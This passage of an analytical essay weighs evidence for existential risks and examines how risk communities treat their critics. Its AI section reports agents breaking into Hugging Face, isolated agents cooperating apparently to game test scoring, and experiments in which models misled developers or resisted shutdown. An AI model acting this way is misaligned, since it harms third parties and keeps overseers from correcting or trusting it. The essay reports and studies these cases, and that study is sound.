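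Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment, before anyone proposed one. As a starting point, he noted that British policy on nuclear waste did not accept a risk of killing about five people if it was above one in a million per year. Anyone at least as strict about killing everybody would need a limit of around $10^{-15}$ per year. Others had suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent replied that we don't normally let people impose an avoidable danger on others just because a larger unavoidable one exists.

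Suspicion of experts with a stake in the collider was justified when they claimed it was safe enough, since that was a judgement about other people's lives. It gave no reason to doubt the number of cosmic rays. CERN helped to fund Kent's work, so his interests would have been a poor guide to his conclusions.

A safety case also depends on the judgement that its reasoning contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall chance of a catastrophe also includes the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is then

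$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Flaws are common enough for this to matter. One of the RHIC arguments had around 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step makes a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who are both well known for worrying about extinction, found a flaw in the safety case for the RHIC collider, which had started five years earlier. Nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and put the risk below $10^{-12}$ per year. This was lower than the original limit, so their work made one possible cause of extinction look less likely.

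The approach in *Probing the Improbable* also has a weakness, because its answer depends on the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that is. Anyone who chooses a number for it is relying on judgement, but so is a physicist who claims near-certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's reviewers, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, but it is hard to believe that any argument about new physics is that unlikely to contain a mistake.

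### Engineered pandemics

Outsiders can confirm that several ingredients of an engineered pandemic exist. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. A Canadian team later made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Dangerous microbes have also escaped from secure buildings. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military facility killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists couldn't settle the matter until they visited in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

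None of this shows that a pandemic could kill everyone. To do that, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and overcome quarantines, vaccines and natural resistance. Only a few specialists can judge whether anyone could design such a pathogen, and those who think it possible have good reason not to explain how. An American advisory board at first asked the bird flu researchers to withhold details of their methods, though it later agreed to publication. Secrecy may be wise, but the public then has to take the specialists' word on the most important step in the argument, whether such a pathogen could be made. The elite objection is therefore stronger here than for asteroids, even though nobody doubts that dangerous pathogens exist.

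Claims about smaller disasters are easier to test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates from specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When researchers tested this, a model already on the market had reached it. The 1.5% is still a matter of opinion, but outsiders can check the test result, which shows that the specialists underestimated the technology.

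### When the evidence is mostly judgement

Toby Ord published the best-known estimates of existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave asteroids and comets one in a million, engineered pandemics one in 30, and AI that doesn't share human goals one in 10. Ord said each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The asteroid figure comes from counting these objects and tracking their orbits, so a reader who distrusts Ord can get it from an astronomer. The pandemic and AI figures are his own judgement, based on a great deal of reading.

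In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring such judgements closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, with 80 experts on existential risk or on particular dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They also read what other teams had written. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers.

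| Cause | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe within a century | Experts (2022): extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters (2022): extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

The tournament figures are medians, and Ord's cover more than extinction, so his should be higher. The gap between experts and superforecasters is harder to explain. Both groups had months to read each other's reasons and a financial incentive to be persuasive, yet they hardly changed their forecasts on AI. The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration to find out why. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A critic could reasonably suspect that the experts' higher numbers came partly from their social circles, but the experts, like researchers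 at the AI laboratories, may have been worried before they joined those circles.

So far, neither group has shown that it deserves more trust. The institute checked the questions that had come due by 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. People who were more worried about the long run were about as accurate as the rest. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July of that year. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk, though predicting progress in mathematics differs from predicting extinction.

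Newer estimates are higher. The median estimate was 10% among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 and 25% among leaders who attended the existential-risk summit in February 2026, though both figures also include outcomes in which people survive but lose power. The elite objection weakens these claims most, and the summit's figure is the weakest of them because it comes from a small group selected for their interest in the subject and nobody can recalculate it. A reader who discounts it heavily will end up close to her earlier belief, as in the earlier arithmetic about testimony.

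### What outsiders can check about AI

Discounting the percentages leaves the argument behind them. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual case for loss of control in five steps:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its goals are, an AI will probably find it useful to keep running and to acquire resources.
3. AI may become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly, by improving itself.
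4. It will resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.
5. By then, people will be unable to regain control.

The first step now has plenty of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not want them to do. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents, so we don't have to take OpenAI's word that they did harm. An independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had cooperated, apparently to work out how their test was scored. METR has close ties to the risk communities, so a sceptic may want to discount its account of the agents' motives, but those ties are no reason to doubt that the break-in happened.

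Most of the evidence for the second and fourth steps comes from experiments. Since 2024, researchers have reported models that misled their developers during training or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Critics answer that the researchers often designed the situations to provoke such behaviour. That is a fair point about how common the behaviour is in normal use, but other laboratories can repeat the experiments and change the set-up.

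The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was published in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also found that models could more often tell tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio is worried about it, but the report is hard to dismiss as propaganda because it says plainly that the systems it assessed weren't capable of it.

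The evidence for the third step is incomplete. AI companies say their models write much of their code, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and faster programming might not lead to runaway improvement. The fifth step still rests on argument, because nobody has faced an AI that people couldn't eventually stop. So the elite objection has much more force against the claim that an AI agent will probably kill us all than against the claim that AI agents sometimes do harmful things their makers didn't intend, which it weakens only a little.

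### The case from dependence

Some critics attack the last steps directly, without asking who believes them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these things to us. According to the essay, AI doesn't compete with us because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligent AI would presumably realise this and want to keep us alive for the same reason that we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen.

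AI could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, including mines, ports, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues think this is a long way off, partly because robots are improving much more slowly than software. Each major step towards it would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would too, and Richards and colleagues say that step would be alarming however intelligent the AI was. They accept that extinction is possible and that some people should study it, but they oppose making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

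Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, but readers can assess his argument without trusting him. It is strong against predictions that AI will kill everyone within a few years, because an AI that did so while it still needed power-station workers would soon run out of electricity.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that these checkpoints underestimate a superintelligence. It could make money in financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They think it would be better to intervene before such a system exists. That requires people to recognise that they are about to build one, and to agree to stop. Models have developed abilities that their makers didn't foresee, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

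This reply is more convincing about recognition and cooperation than about what a superintelligence could do. Defining a superintelligence as something that outperforms people at almost everything doesn't show that it could get round any obstacle. To mine copper, for example, it would still need robots or people who were willing to work for it. The second possibility is a problem for Richards and colleagues too, because depending on people wouldn't prevent an AI from controlling them. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some of us alive but not to leave us in charge, just as kings ruled the peasants they depended on for food.

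The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, which is a kind of checkpoint, before the company realised what was happening. People did then notice and intervene, as OpenAI paused some of its training and later shelved a model. But they acted after the damage was done, which is tolerable for a break-in and might not be for something more serious.

Richards and colleagues also compare the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They suggest that people who really thought AI might kill everyone would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Most AI researchers don't want this, which Richards and colleagues take as a sign that the researchers don't really believe it. But this is an appeal to what a group of people think, and we can discount it like any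 other. Researchers whose careers depend on AI have reasons to carry on whether or not it is dangerous. Many members of the public, who have less to lose from a slowdown, say that they want one.

### How low should the bar be?

Perhaps we don't need a good estimate of the risk to know it deserves attention. Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone would be about the worst mistake possible, so Price thinks the burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

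His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management said it was aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price suggests comparing AI with commercial flying. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might end the species. Kent would probably think this limit far too high, because a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths.

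Price's argument largely avoids the elite objection. The superforecasters were the more sceptical group in the tournament, and their estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times Price's limit of one in ten million. A critic who thinks the risk communities swayed even the superforecasters could divide that estimate by a thousand and still be above the limit. To get below it, she would need to be almost certain that AI won't cause extinction, and the case from dependence isn't strong enough to justify that much confidence about the rest of the century.

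An obvious objection is that a bar this low lets in almost any claim with high enough stakes, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't somehow cause a disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues considered the pencil case and answered that when nobody can suggest how dropping it would cause a disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer doesn't rule out strangelets, because physicists could describe how they might cause a disaster.

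Price answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are nowhere near tiny. Both answers depend on people's judgement, which is what the critics were questioning. They are still reasonably convincing for AI, because the sceptical forecasters' numbers aren't tiny either, and because some of the early steps in the argument no longer have to be taken on trust. They would be much less convincing for a danger that only its discoverers took seriously.

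A risk can also deserve attention without justifying any particular remedy. Reviewing a collider's safety takes a few physicists some months, and it would be worth doing even for a very small risk. Cancelling the collider is a much greater sacrifice. Drastic remedies may also carry catastrophic risks of their own, which deserve attention even if they are unlikely. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI because of a 0.38% chance of extinction should also consider the chance that the ban would lead to something nearly as bad, such as the lasting emergency powers that Cremer and Kemp fear.

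## How have these communities treated their critics?

Readers can only judge the arguments they hear, so it matters whether members of the risk communities keep good objections to themselves, and whether anyone listens when critics speak up. For each well-known dispute, we can ask whether the critic could publish, whether anyone answered, what consequences the critic faced, and whether anything changed.

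Some insiders think that effective altruists welcome criticism of their arguments but resist criticism of their money, leaders and power. This would be unsurprising, since most people accept criticism of their work more easily than criticism of their boss. But it is difficult to test, because most of the evidence consists of critics' own accounts of how they were treated. Suppressed criticism usually leaves no trace, which makes the record look better than it should, but critics who got a friendly hearing also have less reason to write about it, which has the opposite effect.

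### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on its blog (GiveWell 2010) that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he didn't think donors should support the Singularity Institute, a small charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that worked on those risks and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

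Two years later, Karnofsky explained his objections at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted only on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent machine goals that fit with ours. Karnofsky argued that switching on such a machine would end in catastrophe more than 90% of the time, even if the institute believed it had succeeded and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its reasoning. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, a "tool" like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver. An "agent" would also carry out the action it calculated to be best. He saw no reason why very advanced AI couldn't be a tool.

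He was just as critical of the organisation, saying that it had several features he associated with ineffective charities and that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating.

The institute took this well. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. He and Yudkowsky published replies, and Karnofsky answered them. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser said the institute was going through comprehensive changes. One LessWrong member started *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a set of separate discussions, so that each objection would get proper attention. Readers of the institute's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* also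 discussed the institute's fundraising and a theft from it.

The institute admitted its organisational failings more readily than it gave up its arguments, which is nearly the opposite of what the insiders' theory predicts. But Karnofsky was an unusually easy critic to listen to. He didn't need the institute's money, and he had said he would probably try to raise money for it if it convinced him. Muehlhauser was also fairly new to his job, and people admit to incompetence more easily when much of it was someone else's.

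The two sides kept talking. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Dario Amodei debating superintelligence with Yudkowsky. A few months later, in *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were still trying to find out what Karnofsky believed, twenty months after their long exchange. Yudkowsky said that if Karnofsky had ever explained his views on existential risk at length, he must have missed it, and Muehlhauser said that his own last guess had been wrong.

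Karnofsky eventually changed his mind about how much support work on AI risk deserved. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the institute's supporters he had met thought its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a priority and gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $3.75 million the next year.

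A sceptic could say that the community won Karnofsky over by befriending him, but AI also made a lot of progress between 2012 and 2016, and he had promised to keep looking into the question. Events have only partly proved him wrong. AI has not remained a tool, since companies have turned chatbots into agents, but they didn't build those agents by writing down a machine's goals and trusting a proof, the plan he had warned against.

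### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were in a much weaker position. They were early-career researchers at institutions that hoped for money from the people whose ideas the pair criticised. When they released their 2021 paper on the field's methods and definitions, they said that it was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom they had chosen for their expected scepticism.

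Cremer and Kemp say many of their reviewers behaved admirably, disagreeing politely and improving the arguments. Others accused them of bad intentions. By their account, some reviewers, often senior scholars, told them the criticism was invalid because the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop them from publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. Other people privately thanked them for saying what they wouldn't dare to say themselves.

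The paper was published despite the attempts to stop it. Cremer and Kemp say they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They don't say that they lost a grant, and they admit that they don't know whether the fear of funders was justified. Theirs is the only detailed account, and they don't name the people who tried to stop the paper, so nobody can ask those people for their side. One reader wanted to know what "tried to prevent" meant in practice. An anonymous group of effective altruists later wrote that the dispute had caused serious conflict at Kemp's institute in Cambridge for much of 2021. This supports their account a little, though less than a named witness would.

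Funders replied quickly and well. William MacAskill said it pained him to hear what had happened, and offered to help fund criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had said funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, said it was interested in funding critiques.

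If the donors all meant what they said, then senior researchers had tried to suppress a paper to please people who didn't want it suppressed. That is less sinister than a donor silencing critics, but the result could be the same, because people who depend on a donor will try to guess what he wants and may guess wrong.

It doesn't take much fear to produce this effect. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, Ozzie Gooen, who runs a research organisation in the movement, asks whether an employee should criticise even a friendly manager if there is a 3% chance of lasting resentment. We can apply his figure to a researcher who expects to live on grants from a few connected funders for the next ten years. If there is a 3% chance that a critical essay would end those grants, its expected cost to her is

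$$0.03 \times 10 \text{ years} = 0.3 \text{ years}$$

of income, or nearly four months' pay. She may get nothing in return, since the benefits of a good criticism go mostly to other people. She could reasonably decide to keep quiet even if she thinks the funders are almost certainly sincere.

Readers also argued with the paper itself. One thought it covered far too much and asserted things it should have argued for, and said this was the main reason for the hostility. Another objected to its suggestion that a long future without industry needn't be terrible, because nearly half of all children in such a world might die. Others answered that you can oppose particular technologies, such as face recognition used by governments, without opposing technology in general.

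One reader made the most worrying suggestion, that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful, mistaken arguments. Several others firmly rejected it. No funder can support everyone, and consistently bad work is a good reason to stop funding it. But when the work attacks the funder's own views, the funder is the least suitable judge of whether it is bad. The reader who made the suggestion acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

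Cremer and Kemp also wanted effective altruists to break up the big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and let members influence how the movement spends its money. Little of that happened soon afterwards, but their request for more paid criticism was more successful.

### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 effective altruists held a competition for the best criticism of their own movement. *Announcing a contest* offered $100,000 for work submitted by 1 September. The organisers received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

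More than half of the money, $65,000, went to the three top entries, which criticized arguments and methods. One rebuilt GiveWell's models of how much good its charities do and found problems with them. Another reviewed an influential forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, and the third proposed a new approach to population ethics, which deals with choices that affect who will exist.

The judges also rewarded criticism of powerful organisations. Three of the seven runners-up, who got $5,000 each, criticised the Centre for Effective Altruism, Animal Charity Evaluators and $200 million of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice. Several judges were affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the three entries together got only an eighth of the prize money, and two of the three authors used pseudonyms.

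Another runner-up was Michael Nielsen, who described "EA judo", the habit of answering a critic by saying that he has merely shown how to do effective altruism better. The contest itself could be seen as an example. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, then asked readers to notice which kinds the organisers had announced they would not reward. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the movement rarely questioned. Many of the judges disagreed with him, but they gave him $1,000.

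In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reports dozens of new points but says most critics repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. This might mean that effective altruists ignore their critics, or that the critics don't read each other. The judge planned a public list of valid criticisms to help find out which. The list is a sensible idea because it would let critics see whether an old complaint had been answered or forgotten.

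"The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest" later became the best-known of the losing entries. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The essay argued that relying on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited them. It complained that 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while the movement was taking his money. A judge listed the essay among the non-winning entries worth reading before Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November.

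The essay did not predict the fraud, so it would be unfair to blame the judges as if they had passed over a correct prediction. Among 341 criticisms, one or two were bound to look prescient after almost any disaster. But the author's complaint would have been reasonable even if Bankman-Fried had turned out to be honest. Effective altruists had spent years examining charities that distribute malaria nets, and they could have examined their second-largest source of money with the same care.

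### The anonymous critics of 2023

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better*, a criticism of more than 20,000 words. They called the movement homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and said its most important decisions were unaccountable. They published anonymously because they thought being named might cost them future funding.

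*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, by ConcernedEAs, distinguishes "shallow" from "deep" criticism of effective altruism. A shallow critic might say that the movement should rate some project 12% higher. A deep critic attacks the movement's basic assumptions or prominent figures, sounds like an outsider, or has different politics. ConcernedEAs say effective altruists love shallow criticism and resist deep criticism, and that deep critics learn to pretend to be ignorant and ask innocent questions.

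The label "deep" covers criticisms that may be received very differently. The contest gave $20,000 to someone who wanted to rethink population ethics from the ground up, which is about as deep as a criticism of arguments can be. Effective altruists may mainly resist attacks on prominent people, or mainly resist left-wing politics, but we can't find out which if we count both as deep. We also might judge a criticism shallow because people welcomed it.

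Some readers replied that deep criticism gets a poor reception when it is bad. One asked for a single high-quality example that hadn't received enough attention, and another offered the essay on conflicts of interest. A third cited the philosopher Alice Crary as a deep critic, called her arguments weak, and doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund people who called it morally corrupt. Others suspected that the authors wanted effective altruism to become more left-wing, and asked whether they would be equally open to critics on the right. A reader who had worked with charities and academics said they became prickly much sooner.

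These are fair replies to the claim about arguments, but they don't address the authors' fear of losing money, which would be a problem even if all their arguments were bad. Funders had told applicants to feel free to share their real views, and the authors accepted that this was sincere. But the authors had also noticed who got grants, and said they had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it weren't "value-aligned" enough. Outsiders can't check this. ConcernedEAs later said they would probably stay anonymous until the movement sent "costly signals" that it was safe to speak, meaning it would have to do more than promise.

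Readers of the movement's forum voted the post up to 261 points and discussed it at length. Later that year Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy and Gooen led a review of possible reforms, with contributions from about a dozen other people. Wise (2023) summarised the work that November in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*. The review was a response to a terrible year as much as to the post, and two of its three leaders worked for organisations that the critics wanted to reform. The anonymous critics worried most about the concentration of funding, and nearly two years later AI safety still had one dominant donor.

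### A critic they invite to speak

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised effective altruism for years under his own name. In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) announced a blog about his doubts while he was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close ties to the movement. He first called the blog Ineffective Altruism and later renamed it Reflective Altruism. He has since become a professor at Vanderbilt University. His criticism doesn't seem to have ended his relationship with the Oxford institute, since *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, introduced him as a senior affiliate there.

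In a comment on Gooen's essay, he wrote that effective altruists regularly invite him to speak because of the blog, and that they are more open to criticism than many other communities he belongs to, including academic ones. He also said that he had been frightened at times, that he sometimes has to change how he speaks to be heard, and that people get angrier when the subject is inclusion and belonging. He didn't want to speak for people who make other kinds of criticism.

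The contest's judges gave Thorstad $1,000 for a paper about how much value people who think extinction is likely should place on preventing it. They then gave another $1,000 to a reader for a good reply in the comments. More institutions should do this, because a criticism is much more useful when somebody has a reason to answer it carefully.

Thorstad says that when leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism, the most common reason is that referees think the positions he attacks are too weak to be worth discussing. The movement's members may be among his most attentive readers because many of his colleagues don't take its views seriously enough to argue with them.

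Thorstad also has the independence that Cremer and Kemp lacked. On his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, he asked for about $1,000 to cover two years of running costs. He took no salary from the blog and had a Templeton Foundation grant for unrelated work. He joked that readers who think extinction is close might consider him one of the worst people ever born. People can enjoy listening to a critic without doing what he recommends, and there is little sign that Thorstad has changed how the movement spends its money.

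Critics probably meet indifference more often than hostility. In a reply to *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, Matthew Dahlhausen wrote that people who don't share an organisation's perspective face an enormous burden of proof to get its attention, while someone who does share it can get an enthusiastic response with a few confident sentences. One of Gooen's readers made a similar complaint about AI safety. He said that two critical posts by a well-qualified machine-learning researcher had attracted one or two thoughtful comments at best.

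### Silence by contract

OpenAI had a more direct way to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist with ties to effective altruism, revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to her report, quoted in Willison (2024), they weren't even allowed to acknowledge that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke their promise, they could lose all the shares they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

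OpenAI isn't part of the effective altruist movement, but many people in the risk communities have worked there, and outsiders rely on them to learn what its newest systems can do. When a researcher leaves a company and says nothing bad about it, we would normally take this as a small sign that nothing was badly wrong. The agreements made this silence almost worthless as evidence, because a researcher who would lose his savings by speaking might say nothing even if something was badly wrong.

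Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also said the clause should never have been in the company's documents and he hadn't known about it. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad powers over employees' shares. OpenAI promised to release former employees from the agreements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had released everyone, because anyone still bound by the contract couldn't say so.

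The risk communities took the critics' side in this case. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, and members of the effective altruist forum posted a *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*. One of them argued that the agreement was probably unenforceable because a company can't usually add new terms to a contract without offering something in return, though he hadn't seen the contracts. LessWrong users then asked whether other labs did the same. That July, a co-founder of Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

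Critics accused OpenAI of intimidation again in October 2025. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, the company had sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring plans, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the groups. Joshua Achiam, a senior safety researcher at the company, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk. By September 2026, Jacob Coxon could denounce two former employers and have a senior Anthropic researcher publicly agree with him.

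### Arguments or power?

Nobody seems to have surveyed people in the risk communities about the criticisms they choose not to make. The closest evidence is *Updates on community health survey results*, for which Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 effective altruists around the end of 2023. Of the 304 who gave reasons for dissatisfaction with the community, 22% cited its choice of causes as a very important reason and 20% cited its leadership. Nearly half of all respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had since FTX collapsed, and about a quarter disagreed.

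In a confidential survey, people complained about leaders roughly as often as they complained about priorities. If they complained about leaders far less often in public, that would be good evidence that something discouraged them from doing so openly, but nobody appears to have counted the public complaints. The survey probably missed many of the most dissatisfied people because they had left the community.

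Gooen suggests an alternative to the insiders' theory. He thinks effective altruists find it easy to criticise global health charities partly because GiveWell's staff weren't friends with the people they evaluated. People who could evaluate longtermist organisations tend to go to the same conferences as the people who run them, and may later want a job or a grant from them. Gooen has worked in grantmaking and knows many of the funders, but says they still make him nervous.

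This explanation fits the episodes better. Karnofsky told donors that an organisation was badly run, and it thanked him, because he didn't depend on it. According to *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing*, a researcher at Rethink Priorities said his managers had told him off for a much milder remark. He had written to Open Philanthropy that effective altruists shouldn't fund many researchers on the welfare of wild animals, because he didn't think the cause was very promising. Under the insiders' theory, this criticism should have been welcome because it concerned an argument about priorities, but he was an employee writing to a major funder.

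Criticism of money and leadership may seem less welcome mainly because the people who know most about an organisation's money and leaders usually work for it or want its grants, whereas anyone can find a mistake in population ethics by reading published work. To test whether the subject also matters, someone could ask people with secure jobs elsewhere and people who live on the movement's grants to describe the last objection they decided not to publish. If both groups had mostly kept quiet about leaders, that would support the insiders' theory that the subject matters. If the grant recipients had kept quiet about every subject, a second source of income would help more than promises to welcome criticism.

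## What makes disagreement about existential risk informed and open-minded?

A critic with a secure job can speak freely, but she may still be ignored or misunderstand what she is criticising. The philosopher Helen Longino sets out the conditions a community must meet to benefit from criticism. She writes about science, and thinks its objectivity depends less on individual scientists' open-mindedness than on how they criticise one another. A biologist is unlikely to notice an assumption that all her colleagues share, but someone from another field might. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino argues that when a community meets her conditions, no set of assumptions can dominate merely because it is common or goes unnoticed.

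### Longino's four conditions

Longino's conditions are venues, uptake, public standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority. A venue is a public place for criticism, and Longino wants criticism there to have nearly the same standing as original work. Existential-risk communities have forums where anyone can post, and they have occasionally offered prizes to critics. But many of their most important decisions are about grants, and funders often make these decisions in private. A funder could apply the venue condition by publishing its reasons for each large grant alongside a critic's reply.

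Uptake means that members respond to criticism and that their beliefs change over time because of it. They don't have to agree with every critic. But if a community thanks its critics for ten years without changing its beliefs, either the critics were all wrong or the members weren't listening. An outsider could test for uptake by taking the best criticisms from five years ago and checking which ones members answered and which ones changed a budget or an estimate.

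When a community makes its standards public, critics can show that a claim fails to meet them. Suppose a funder says it supports research with clear methods and results that others can check. A rejected applicant can then point to a funded project that meets those standards less well. If the funder really cares whether applicants seem "value-aligned", as some anonymous effective altruists have alleged, the applicant has nothing to appeal to.

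This condition causes a problem when the critic objects to the community's goals. Members who want to reduce the chance of extinction can dismiss someone who asks them to care more about present injustice, because her criticism doesn't help them achieve that goal. Longino wants goals to be open to criticism too. The sensible answer is to hold one discussion about how to achieve the goals and another about the goals themselves. The chair of a seminar on asteroid orbits can fairly refuse to discuss whether the money should have gone to hospitals, but somebody has to hold another meeting where people can discuss it.

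Tempered equality is the easiest condition to misunderstand. Longino says it imposes "duties of inclusion" but doesn't give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or past record. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens with the hard case of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa drew attention to a few scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Researchers later estimated that his government's delay in providing treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths. Other scientists had heard the dissidents and answered them with evidence, but the dissidents carried on as before. Critics also have a duty of uptake, and those who ignore every answer lose their claim to further attention.

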